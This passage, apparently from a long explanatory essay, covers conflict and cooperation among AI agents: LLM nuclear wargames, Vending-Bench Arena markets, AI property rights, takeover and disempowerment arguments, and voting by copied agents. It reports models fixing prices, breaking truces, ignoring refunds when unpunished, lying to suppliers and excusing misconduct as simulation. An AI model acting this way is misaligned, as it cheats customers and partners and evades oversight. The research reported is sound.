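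Agents can also avoid clashes by announcing what they're working on. In *Before the Pull Request* (2026), coding agents could claim a task for a limited time and see a shared record of what the others had done. Agents could ignore the claims. With claims and the record together, the share of finished work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and the number of different tasks completed per round more than tripled. Claims alone didn't stop agents from rediscovering what a teammate already knew. However, these agents were on the same team and had every reason to respect a claim, while a rival could use the same record to find out what to sabotage.

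No other team seems to have repeated the language experiment by December 2026. The closest later work is *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), in which each programmer gives a task to a separate agent, and the agents may not know about each other. It varies when the agents act, what they can see, whether they can talk, and how their changes are merged. The finished code has to pass the tests for both tasks. This setup is closer to ordinary office work than Anthropic's, but it assumes that both users can get what they want, so it can't show what agents do when one of them must lose.

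### Models in command of states

Researchers have studied open conflict between models for longer in wargames, where each model plays the leader of a country. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight nations over 14 days, with the same model running all eight. Each day, every nation could send messages and choose up to three actions, which ranged from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. The team tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three openings. The first followed an invasion, the second a cyberattack, and the third was neutral, although even there some nations had instructions to change the world order and others to preserve it.

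All five models built up their armed forces, and none became significantly calmer over the two weeks. Nations controlled by GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up between 0.13% and 0.21% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, or about one per run for GPT-3.5. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. This suggests that such training matters a great deal, at least for models of that generation. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say the wording of the prompts probably affected the results.

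Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a similar test with the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, a model led each of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and at the same time secretly chose an action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

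In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller weapons meant for use against military forces. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, an attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
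| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. The model reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a less extreme action, which the simulation's accident rule raised to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

No model used any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of choices. Threats rarely worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25% of the time. Announcements were also a poor guide to behaviour, as the theory of private information predicts. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than announced 70% of the time, and its opponents failed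 to adjust.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time, by Payne's count. When there was a deadline, it won six of eight games and used those weapons every time. If the deadline caused the change, a developer that tests a model only in open-ended situations could badly misjudge it. But Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular crisis stories, so something else in those stories could explain the change.

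The rules also discouraged compromise. Every game produced a winner, by knockout or by the final balance between the sides, so the two countries couldn't both succeed by dividing the territory. In one scenario, a model was told that its opportunity might not come again, and one leader's profile included a taste for risk. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. A model that escalates under these conditions may be playing the part it was given, and it loses nothing lasting if its imaginary country is destroyed.

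A larger study of single decisions, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers. Gemini recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

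These rates are closer to Payne's than they look, because his games gave the models many chances to escalate. An average game had about 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games would include at least one. Payne's figure of 95% is still about twice that. His models were responding to attacks and trying to win, whereas those in the benchmark answered one question at a time, with no opponent.

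The benchmark also gives the clearest sign that the models were role-playing. Jensen and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The models may have been predicting what North Korea would do, or judging what would suit its situation. Neither would reveal much about how the same model would treat a rival agent on a server.

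The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, changing the order of the options each time, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of prompts. This instability is a reason for caution about Payne's games between copies of the same model, because he ran only one game per model. Claude's game against itself ended in a knockout after seven turns, while GPT-5.2's lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. The two games also used different scenarios, so the difference in outcomes may be due to the scenarios or chance as much as to the models.

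## Markets: rivalry through prices and property

When three Claude agents fought over a server, nobody owned the program, so an agent could keep its version running only by keeping the others out. In a market, each thing has an owner, and anyone else who wants it has to offer the owner something in return.

### What a sale changes

Suppose agent A owns 100 hours of computing time, worth 5 an hour to A and 9 an hour to B. If B buys them at 7 an hour, A receives 700 for hours it values at 500, and B pays 700 for hours it values at 900. Each gains 200. Economists call the combined 400 the gains from trade. Any price between 5 and 9 leaves both better off, and the price determines how they share the gain. At 6, for example, A gains 100 and B gains 300.

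Now suppose a third agent, C, would pay up to 8 an hour. If A sells to the highest bidder, B has to pay slightly more than 8 and C gets no hours. But C keeps its money and everything else it owned, so it can look for computing time elsewhere, whereas the losers in Tullock's model of a contest never recover their effort. B's payment also goes to A instead of being wasted.

Haggling can still fail, because A doesn't know how much B would pay. If the hours are worth only 6 each to B and A holds out for 8, there is no sale, and together they miss a gain of 100. That loss is small compared with the harm from a fight, which the same kind of misjudgment can cause when the alternative to a deal is force.

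The hours go to whoever will pay the most, who may not be the one who needs them most. If the hospital that wanted 40 hours can afford only 3 an hour, it gets none, however many patients are waiting. A market can therefore keep rivals from fighting and still produce a result that most people would call wrong.

### What the market does not supply

All of this assumes that B can't simply take the hours. B gains 900 by stealing them and only 200 by buying them, so it does better to steal unless it expects to lose more than 700 as a result. Either side can also cheat in the sale. If B pays first, A can keep both the money and the hours and end up with 1,200 instead of 700, and if A delivers first, B can refuse to pay. Hobbes thought that whoever performs first can't count on the other side to perform unless some power can compel it to.

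Regular trade can provide part of this assurance. Suppose A sells B 100 hours every week at 7 each, and would never deal with B again after a theft. If B steals one week's hours, it saves the 700 it would have paid but loses the 200 it would have gained from trade in each later week. B therefore does better by paying if it expects at least four more weeks of trade. The calculation changes if B can seize the whole cluster, because then it no longer needs A.

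The Dutch East India Company wanted a monopoly on nutmeg from the Banda Islands, at the time almost the only source, but the islanders kept selling to its competitors. In 1621 the company, which had its own soldiers, conquered the islands and killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people who lived there. The company existed to trade for profit, but nobody was strong enough to make it respect the islanders' property.

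In most human markets, a state keeps the property registers, runs the courts and punishes theft. Markets between AI agents have so far relied on people for this protection. In Project Deal, for instance, the agents acted for colleagues who would see each other again.

### Does trade make peace?

Some writers have gone further and claimed that commerce makes traders less likely to fight. The French philosopher Montesquieu wrote in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that peace is the natural effect of trade, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other. He also thought that commerce makes manners gentler, but he did not think it unites individuals as it unites nations. He observed that in very commercial countries, people do even small acts of humanity only for money.

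The bargaining model makes his claim about nations precise. In the first-strike example, no peaceful division was stable because the advantage of striking first, 0.3, exceeded the combined costs of fighting, 0.2. If a war would also end trade worth 0.1 to each side, the combined costs rise to 0.4. Both sides then prefer any division that gives A between 0.55 and 0.65 to striking first.

Trade helps less if one side depends on it much more than the other. If only B would suffer from losing it, A can demand more, just as it made the larger demand when it thought a fight would probably hurt B badly. A may also overestimate how much B will concede.

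The political scientist Erik Gartzke tested a broader version of the idea in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007). He found that in the second half of the twentieth century, pairs of states had fewer military disputes when their economies were developed, their financial markets were open and their governments had similar interests. He argued that a rich country gains little from conquest, because its wealth depends on skills and investment that an army can't easily seize. Open financial markets also help with the problem of private information. Leaders whose threats scare away investors harm their own economy, so a rival has more reason to believe the threats and settle.

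Gartzke also claimed that these factors explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Allan Dafoe disputed this in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace* (2011). He traced Gartzke's result to leaving out some communist countries and the years before 1966, controlling for region, and handling time incorrectly. His criticism mainly concerns whether markets can replace democracy as an explanation, so markets may still reduce conflict alongside democracy.

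A more basic problem is that states trade less when they expect to fight, so peace can cause trade as well as result from it. When Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny allowed for both effects in *Trade Still Follows the Flag* (2004), they found that conflict reduced trade but no longer found that trade reduced conflict. Katherine Barbieri (1996) found that closely connected trading partners had more military disputes between 1870 and 1938.

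The best-known counterexample comes from those years. In 1914, Britain was Germany's largest export market and Germany was Russia's largest trading partner, yet by early August Germany was at war with both. The British writer Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable and that war would be futile. The war did little to disprove this, though people often misremember him as having said that war was impossible.

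Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defend the theory that trade restrains war in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012). They point out that the closely connected western powers had settled their crises for decades without fighting. The crisis of 1914 began in the less connected east, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and alliances spread it. This account explains where the war started better than it explains why so much trade between Germany and Russia restrained neither country. German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to resist. This is a commitment problem, and trade can solve it only if losing the trade would hurt more than the expected shift in power.

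### AI agents as rival sellers

Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, shows how AI agents behave when they compete as sellers. Under the rules of the company's *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. It finds suppliers online, orders by email and pays $2 a day for the location. In the Arena, all the machines stand in the same place. Agents may trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

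In July 2026 the competitors were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They could email each other under pseudonyms and soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Across all the games, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 dropped one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week, while it and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut Kimi K3's prices.

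Breaking this kind of truce means breaking a promise, but the law wants cartel members to do it because customers then pay less. The count is therefore better evidence of whether rivals can rely on Opus 5's word than of whether it harmed the public. Its treatment of customers is easier to judge. Opus 5 paid them $8.54 in refunds over six games, compared with $655 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty.

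It was right about the penalty, since nobody intervened. Agents could report problems to a management address, but according to TechRepublic, an automatic reply told them that each report "may or may not be acted upon".

When the models competed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Some reports, including those by TechRepublic and Vending Times, give Opus 5 $11,182, which is its average from running a machine alone. Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran a machine alone, but worse when they competed.

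Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a second set of games that allows the same comparison for three newer models. The table shows average final balances.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 |
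| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Every model earned 12% to 37% less with rivals next door. Customers presumably kept some of that money through lower prices, and some of the loss came from splitting the same customers among three machines. The published balances aren't enough to separate the two effects.

None of the three September models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. But all three September models deceived their suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a different supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries.

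Andon Labs describes no tool that lets an agent break or empty a rival's machine. The simulation therefore protects property much better than promises, and most of the misconduct was broken promises and false claims. On the shared server, where nothing protected an agent's work, related models attacked each other directly. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Hirshleifer's result that secure property reduces fighting.

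### How Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 differed

Two Claude models tested within two weeks of each other behaved quite differently in the same market. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and showed none of their deception or attempts to dominate rivals. But it still joined cartels, and after agreeing to one it raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also often threatened a price war against sellers that undercut the agreed price.

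When Opus 4.8 turned down a cartel, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment, while the older Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. In real markets, the threat of punishment restrains an agent only where it expects to get caught.

Fable 5 started all the cartels in its five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also planned to make one competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. In one game it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered passing off an agreement as "market stabilization". Despite its cartels, Fable 5 finished last in profit.

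In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 had more opportunities to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents. But the share of emails in which it tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's, so the number of emails explains only part of the difference.

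Both models sometimes identified their setting as a simulation, and Fable 5 used this to excuse its behaviour. Andon Labs noticed that it still refused to commit insurance fraud, even when pushed. The company speculates that Fable 5 avoids what is easy to detect, but its training may simply have covered fraud better than cartels.

### Peace at the buyers' expense

A price war is a costly conflict among sellers, because all of them would earn more if it stopped. It is not a costly conflict if buyers also count as parties, because they benefit from every price cut. A cartel ends the conflict among sellers by making buyers pay higher prices.

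Anthropic's agents colluded in a pricing game named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, in which buyers take the cheapest offer. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10. If one charged 14, another could take all the customers at 13.99, and the undercutting would continue until the price was barely above 10. One agent pointed out in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin".

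Suppose four sellers agree on a price of 14 and there are 100 buyers. Each seller serves 25 of them and earns 100 per round. A seller that cuts its price by one cent serves all 100 and earns 399 that round. If the others respond with a price war that eliminates everyone's profit, the cheat forgoes 100 in every later round, so cheating pays only if fewer than three rounds remain after the cut.

This can work without the sellers talking, but only if they notice price cuts quickly. A public list of prices can be enough, which may explain how Anthropic's agents managed without a private channel. Human firms have done much the same. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard concluded in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*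 (1997) that publication had probably helped the firms avoid competing.

Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers in a perfectly competitive market also charge the same price. Judging whether sellers colluded requires knowing how far the price stays above cost, but Anthropic gives no price levels for the games without a private channel.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, provide actual quantities for a related game. It is named after the economist Augustin Cournot, and in it sellers choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The price falls as total output rises. In the version with two identical agents, an agent that produces *x* earns

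*x*(15 − *X*),

where *X* is the output of both. This amounts to free production and a price of 15 − *X*. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for each agent to produce 5. The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Pro, began there but settled at 3.75 each. The last column of the table is the buyers' gain, meaning the difference between what the goods were worth to them and what they paid.

| | Price | Each seller earns | Buyers' gain |
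|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, 5 each | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Where the agents settled, 3.75 each | 7.5 | 28.1 | 28.1 |

Together the sellers gained about 6, while the buyers lost about 22. Yao and colleagues call the lower output the social optimum, but their total includes only the agents' payoffs and leaves out the buyers.

The agents reached this outcome through gradual concessions. One cut its output to 4, the other followed, and both were producing 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers made one agent overproduce, the other raised its output to 5 for a round, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back. Cooperation faded in the last two rounds, as one agent produced 4.5 in the second-to-last round and both returned to pure self-interest in the final one.

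These results depended heavily on the instructions. Agents told to maximise only their current-round profit went to the equilibrium. In a companion game about sharing network capacity, the prompt explained how both sides would gain from low bids and advised the agents to punish exploitation. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can run a cartel than that they will start one without being prompted. However, people who deploy pricing agents will normally ask them to pursue long-term profit, a goal that makes a cartel attractive.

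Short-sightedness may limit collusion in practice, because a short-sighted seller will break a cartel for one good day of sales. A study by Harvard researchers and the company behind the Arena had 20 models each run a vending business alone, and Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that they were as short-sighted and biased as people. But short-sightedness is a poor safeguard, because such a seller will also cheat a supplier for a quick gain.

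Hiding information from the sellers looks more promising. When Yao and colleagues showed agents in larger groups only the total output, cooperation broke down, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its profit. A market operator could therefore publish totals and keep individual sales private. Retail prices are harder to hide because buyers have to see them.

The law offers limited protection against collusion. Courts won't enforce a price-fixing deal, and authorities can fine or imprison those who make one. Yet Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and then moved towards similar deals. Competition law also generally targets agreements, and allows a firm to match its rivals' prices if it decides to do so independently. Agents that keep prices high just by watching each other may therefore break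 no law.

### Property and contract rights for AI systems

The agents in these experiments trade with money that belongs, or would belong, to their principals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein instead consider powerful AI systems whose own goals conflict with ours. They propose that the law let such systems own property, make contracts and sue those who wrong them. Their aim is to protect people, so their argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

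Salib and Goldstein see current law as placing people and AI systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma. People may legally switch off or retrain an AI system at any time, and it owns nothing that a court would protect, so it has little to lose by attacking. People who realise this have reason to act first. A single peace treaty would fail because neither side could trust the other to keep it. Many small contracts would put less at risk each time, and the prospect of further trade would give both sides a reason to keep the peace.

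The numbers from the original cluster example show how this could work. Suppose both sides get 50 in a peaceful week, an attacker gets 80 in the week it attacks, and both get 30 in every week after that. An attacker gains 30 in the first week and loses 20 in every later week, so peace is self-enforcing if the chance of another week is always at least 60%. If trade adds 20 for each side in every peaceful week, an attacker gains only 10 and then loses 40 a week, so a 20% chance is enough.

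However, the argument fails if one side can permanently defeat the other. An AI system that could disable its opponents for good and take 80 every week would do better than by trading for 70, however long the trade lasted. The people of the Banda Islands had goods to sell and were willing to sell them, but this did not protect them from conquest. Property rights therefore offer the most protection while neither side can easily defeat the other, and they may fail when one side is much stronger and the weaker side needs them most.

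People would also need something to sell to systems that do everything better. The usual answer is comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a task. Suppose an AI system can design ten machines or repair ten in a day, and a person can design one or repair five. The AI system gives up one design for each repair it does, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. Both gain if the person does the repairs for a price worth more than a fifth of a design but less than a whole one.

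Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but not a wage that anyone can live on. An AI system would run another copy of itself instead of hiring a person if the extra hardware and electricity cost less. People also need land and energy to live, and if the system has other uses for both, it might gain more from taking them than from buying people's work.

Another objection is that property brings power. A system that works day and night and spends nothing on itself could buy up computing power, hire people and pay for political campaigns without breaking a contract. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy and the state as AI systems replace them in both, even if no system attacks. A tax or a limit on holdings might prevent this, but it would also reduce what an AI system gains from keeping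 the peace.

The AI systems would also have to believe that the rights would last. A legislature that grants rights can repeal them, and governments have often confiscated the property of groups they came to fear. An AI system that expected repeal would, like a declining state, have a reason to act while it still had something to defend. Salib and Goldstein's proposal therefore needs a government that can bind itself as well as the AI systems, which ordinary contract law can't provide.

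## Democracy: rivalry for power through votes

Property rights protect a weaker party only while the government upholds them, which gives rivals a reason to fight over who governs. In a democracy, they compete for the power to govern through elections. The winner gains control of the police and the army, and the loser usually accepts the result and prepares for the next election.

### Why losers accept defeat

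The political scientist Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), defines democracy as any system in which competitive elections select the rulers. He argues that elections can keep the peace even if they produce bad governments. To show this, he imagines replacing elections with a coin toss. The winner governs for a term, takes the larger share of the benefits, and then tosses the coin again. Citizens couldn't use this system to reward good rulers, but a loser who expects to win often enough in future does better by waiting than by fighting.

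Suppose A has just lost an election to B. Each term in office is worth 1, and each term in opposition is worth 0.3. Both sides value a benefit next term at 0.9 of the same benefit now, so governing forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If A fights, it loses 1 whatever the outcome and has an even chance of governing forever or getting nothing, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

If A accepts defeat, it gets 0.3 this term. With a chance *q* of winning each later election, it expects 0.3 + 0.7*q* in every later term, and all the later terms together are worth nine times that amount. Accepting defeat is therefore worth

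0.3 + 9(0.3 + 0.7*q*) = 3 + 6.3*q*.

With an even chance at each later election, this comes to 6.15, so A accepts. With a 5% chance it comes to about 3.3, so A fights. Accepting and fighting are worth the same to A when *q* is about 16%, so elections can keep the peace even when one side is much more likely to win.

B also has to be willing to hold the next election. If each side has an even chance of winning, holding the election is worth 6.5 to B when it falls due. If cancelling would start a fight, B gains by cancelling only if it has more than a 75% chance of winning the fight.

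Przeworski (2024), in *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, gives the example of Americans who thought the election of 2000 was a disaster and that of 2004 even worse. They could still hope for 2008, when Barack Obama won. In 1860, by contrast, Abraham Lincoln won with about 40% of the vote, and seven southern states left the union before he took office. Their leaders expected to be outvoted permanently as new states without slavery joined, and they feared losing the slavery on which their wealth depended. In the model's terms, they saw little chance of winning later and expected to lose a great deal in the meantime.

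Przeworski argues that rivals who know how a fight would probably go still can't just divide the benefits to match and skip elections, because no contract can cover every future decision. Somebody has to decide what the contract leaves open, and a permanent ruler could use those decisions to weaken its rivals until it no longer needed to keep its side of the deal. Shifting power causes the same problem in bargaining. Taking turns in office limits how much either side can weaken the other.

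Figures that Przeworski and others published in the 1990s on how long democracies last fit this account. Democracies fell more often when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature, and they were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. But one-party dominance may sometimes result from a democracy's decline, since a party that is already undermining elections will tend to win more seats. Income mattered much more than either factor. A democracy with an income per person below $1,000 a year, in 1985 prices, had an expected life of about eight years, while none had fallen in a country with an income above $6,055. Perhaps people in a rich country live well enough in opposition that fighting isn't worth the risk.

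### What votes reveal

A coin toss and an election can both change who holds power, but only an election gives the rivals information about each other's strength. Przeworski compares voting to flexing muscles. If all citizens are about equally strong and equally armed, the side with more votes would probably win a war, and both sides can see this without fighting.

In the example, A thought it had an even chance of winning a fight. If A concludes from the vote that its real chance is only 40%, fighting is worth 3 instead of 4, and any chance of winning a later election is enough for A to accept defeat. The winner can also see from a large vote for the losing side that it could face serious resistance.

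Votes stop measuring strength when war depends on professional soldiers and advanced weapons. If A loses the election but has the army's support and a 72% chance of winning a fight, fighting is worth 6.2, slightly more than the 6.15 it expects from accepting defeat, even if it has a 50% chance of winning every later election. Przeworski acknowledges this but adds that votes still show who would rebel and over what.

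### Dividing power

James Madison, who played a major part in drafting the American constitution, wanted to limit what anyone could win in a single election. In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), he argued for separate branches of government, whose officials would each have the means and a personal motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He expected the division of power between the federal and state governments to give people further protection.

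Dividing power makes defeat easier to accept. A party that loses the presidency may still control several states or a chamber of the legislature, and the courts may protect its supporters' property. If this raises the value of opposition from 0.3 to 0.4, accepting defeat is worth about 4.3 to A even with a 5% chance of winning each later election, so A accepts. Divided power also makes it harder for B to use its term in office to prepare to win a fight.

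The record of separately elected presidents is less encouraging. By Przeworski's count, presidential democracies had an expected lifespan of 21 years, compared with 72 for parliamentary ones. He suspects the reason is the advantage of holding office, since presidents who ran again won two times out of three. His co-author José Antonio Cheibub later argued that presidential democracies are shorter-lived because they tend to arise in countries where the army has recently ruled. Either way, this evidence covers only one method of dividing power, and doesn't cover courts or federalism.

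Madison's protections also tend to come late. According to *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016), competitive elections are usually the first democratic feature to appear when an autocracy ends, and limits on the executive follow. Those limits may help elections survive, but they can't explain why rivals first agree to hold elections.

### Peace between democracies

Democracies also rarely go to war with each other, but this finding needs a separate explanation. Two states don't take turns governing each other, so a state that loses a dispute can't wait for an election to reverse the result.

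The political scientist Michael Doyle, drawing on Immanuel Kant's essay *Perpetual Peace* (1795), reported in 1983 that liberal states with secure constitutions had never gone to war with each other, although they had fought many wars against other states. This may be because leaders who answer to voters avoid wars that would bring heavy losses, or because they bring habits of compromise to their dealings with other democracies. Their threats may also be easier to believe, because voters punish leaders who back down, and believable threats reduce the problem of private information.

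Other researchers have argued that democracy is not the cause of this peace. David Spiro (1994) pointed out that wars are rare and democracies were few for most of the period, so chance could explain much of the record. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa (1995) found the pattern only after 1945, when most democracies had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. Douglas Gibler argued that settled borders make countries both more peaceful and more democratic, and Gartzke attributed the peace to markets.

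Kosuke Imai and James Lo (2021) calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times as common among pairs of democracies as among other pairs to explain the whole pattern of peace between democracies. That makes a purely accidental link unlikely, but it doesn't settle which feature of democracies prevents war between them. Survey experiments by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013) provide some direct evidence about voters. British and American respondents were less willing to attack a country developing nuclear weapons if they were told it was a democracy.

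Håvard Hegre and colleagues (2001) found that civil war was most common in regimes between full democracy and full autocracy. But James Vreeland (2008) showed that the usual measure of democracy places countries in that middle group partly because they have political violence. When he removed that part of the measure, the pattern disappeared.

None of this research implies that a group of AI agents that vote among themselves would be peaceful toward other groups or toward people. If democracies avoid war because voters fear dying in it, the effect could be much weaker for AI voters that can restore themselves from a backup.

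### When the voters are AI agents

Software can turn into fifteen voters before the polls close, which a human voter can't do. Suppose ten agents are voting on a proposal that three support and seven oppose. If a simple majority decides, the supporters can win by adding five copies of themselves. If the proposal needs 70%, they need 14 copies. A stricter rule therefore increases the number of copies needed but doesn't prevent copying. If the opponents make copies too, the vote turns into one of Tullock's contests, in which both sides use computing power to cancel out each other's votes.

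Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In 2002, John Douceur argued that, except under unrealistic assumptions, a network can't reliably prevent it without a central authority to vouch for identities. Giving one vote to each principal would help as long as every agent works for an identifiable person or firm, although a firm could still set up subsidiaries to get more votes. It would not help with AI systems that pursue their own goals and have no principal.

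A fairer count may also be a worse guide to strength. If fourteen extra copies could fight, counting them would predict the outcome of a conflict more accurately. An agent with a million copies and one vote may see little reason to accept the result. The operator can avoid this by controlling the hardware so tightly that the copies can't fight, but then peace depends on the operator's control, and the vote is only a way to choose a policy.

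Rapid growth in power can also lead the loser of an election to fight. Suppose B wins and will use its term to acquire so much computing power that its chance of winning a fight rises from 50% to 90%. When the next election is due, B expects 8 from fighting and 6.5 from holding the election, so it cancels the election. By then A expects 0 from fighting. Accepting defeat today is therefore worth only the 0.3 that A gets this term, while fighting now is worth 4. A fights, even though both sides would do better under regular elections.

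Shorter terms would give the winner less time to pull ahead. Losses from fighting also matter. If software lost nothing by attacking, the loser would accept defeat only if it had at least about a 32% chance of winning each later election, twice the chance it needed before.

Copies of one model may also vote alike. If seven of ten agents share a model and always agree, they can pass anything under a 70% rule, and the other three can never win a vote the seven oppose. The minority then gets 3 from accepting defeat, less than the 4 it expects from fighting if it thinks it has an even chance of winning. Separate branches of government would not help if copies in every branch cared more about their shared aims than about the power of their own office. But copies of a model don't always agree. The Claude agents on Anthropic's server had the same model and still fought, because their principals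 had given them conflicting orders.

There is little peer-reviewed evidence on how language models vote. In *LLM Voting* (2024), Joshua Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 2 vote on the same choices as people in an earlier experiment. The models' votes changed with the voting method and the order of the options, and their collective results could be less diverse than those of people. Giving each model a different persona reduced some of these biases. The models are now old and had no stake in the projects they voted on, so the study can't show whether an agent would accept a vote that went against its goal.

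Even a voting system that keeps the peace may harm anyone without a vote. After the disputed American presidential election of 1876, the two parties settled without a war. The Republican candidate became president and soon withdrew the federal troops protecting the last Republican governments in the South. Over the following decades, southern states took the vote away from most Black citizens. AI agents could similarly settle their disputes by majority vote and agree to take what they need from people.

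### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (May 2026) describes the most widely reported test of self-government among AI agents. Emergence AI, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, set up five simulated towns of ten agents each. Four towns each used a different model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini) for all their agents, and the fifth mixed all four models. The towns had the same roles, laws and tools, and the simulation was set to last 15 days.

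*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on the same experiment, describes the voting rules. Any agent could go to the town hall and propose a law, a transfer of resources, the creation of a new agent or the removal of an existing one. A proposal needed 70% support, and the proposer's vote counted automatically. A separate AI administrator carried out the proposals that passed. Agents also had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out.

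The table combines the company's figures with the proposal counts and voting percentages from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. Gizmodo treats the percentages as shares of proposals passed, but Emergence AI describes the Claude town's 98% as a share of individual votes, so the other percentages are presumably shares of votes too.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Proposals | Votes in favour | New articles in the constitution |
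|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 58 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 26 | 73% | 12 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 59 | 63% | 15 |
| Grok | 183 | 0, after about four days | 10 | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | 2 | no votes | 0 |

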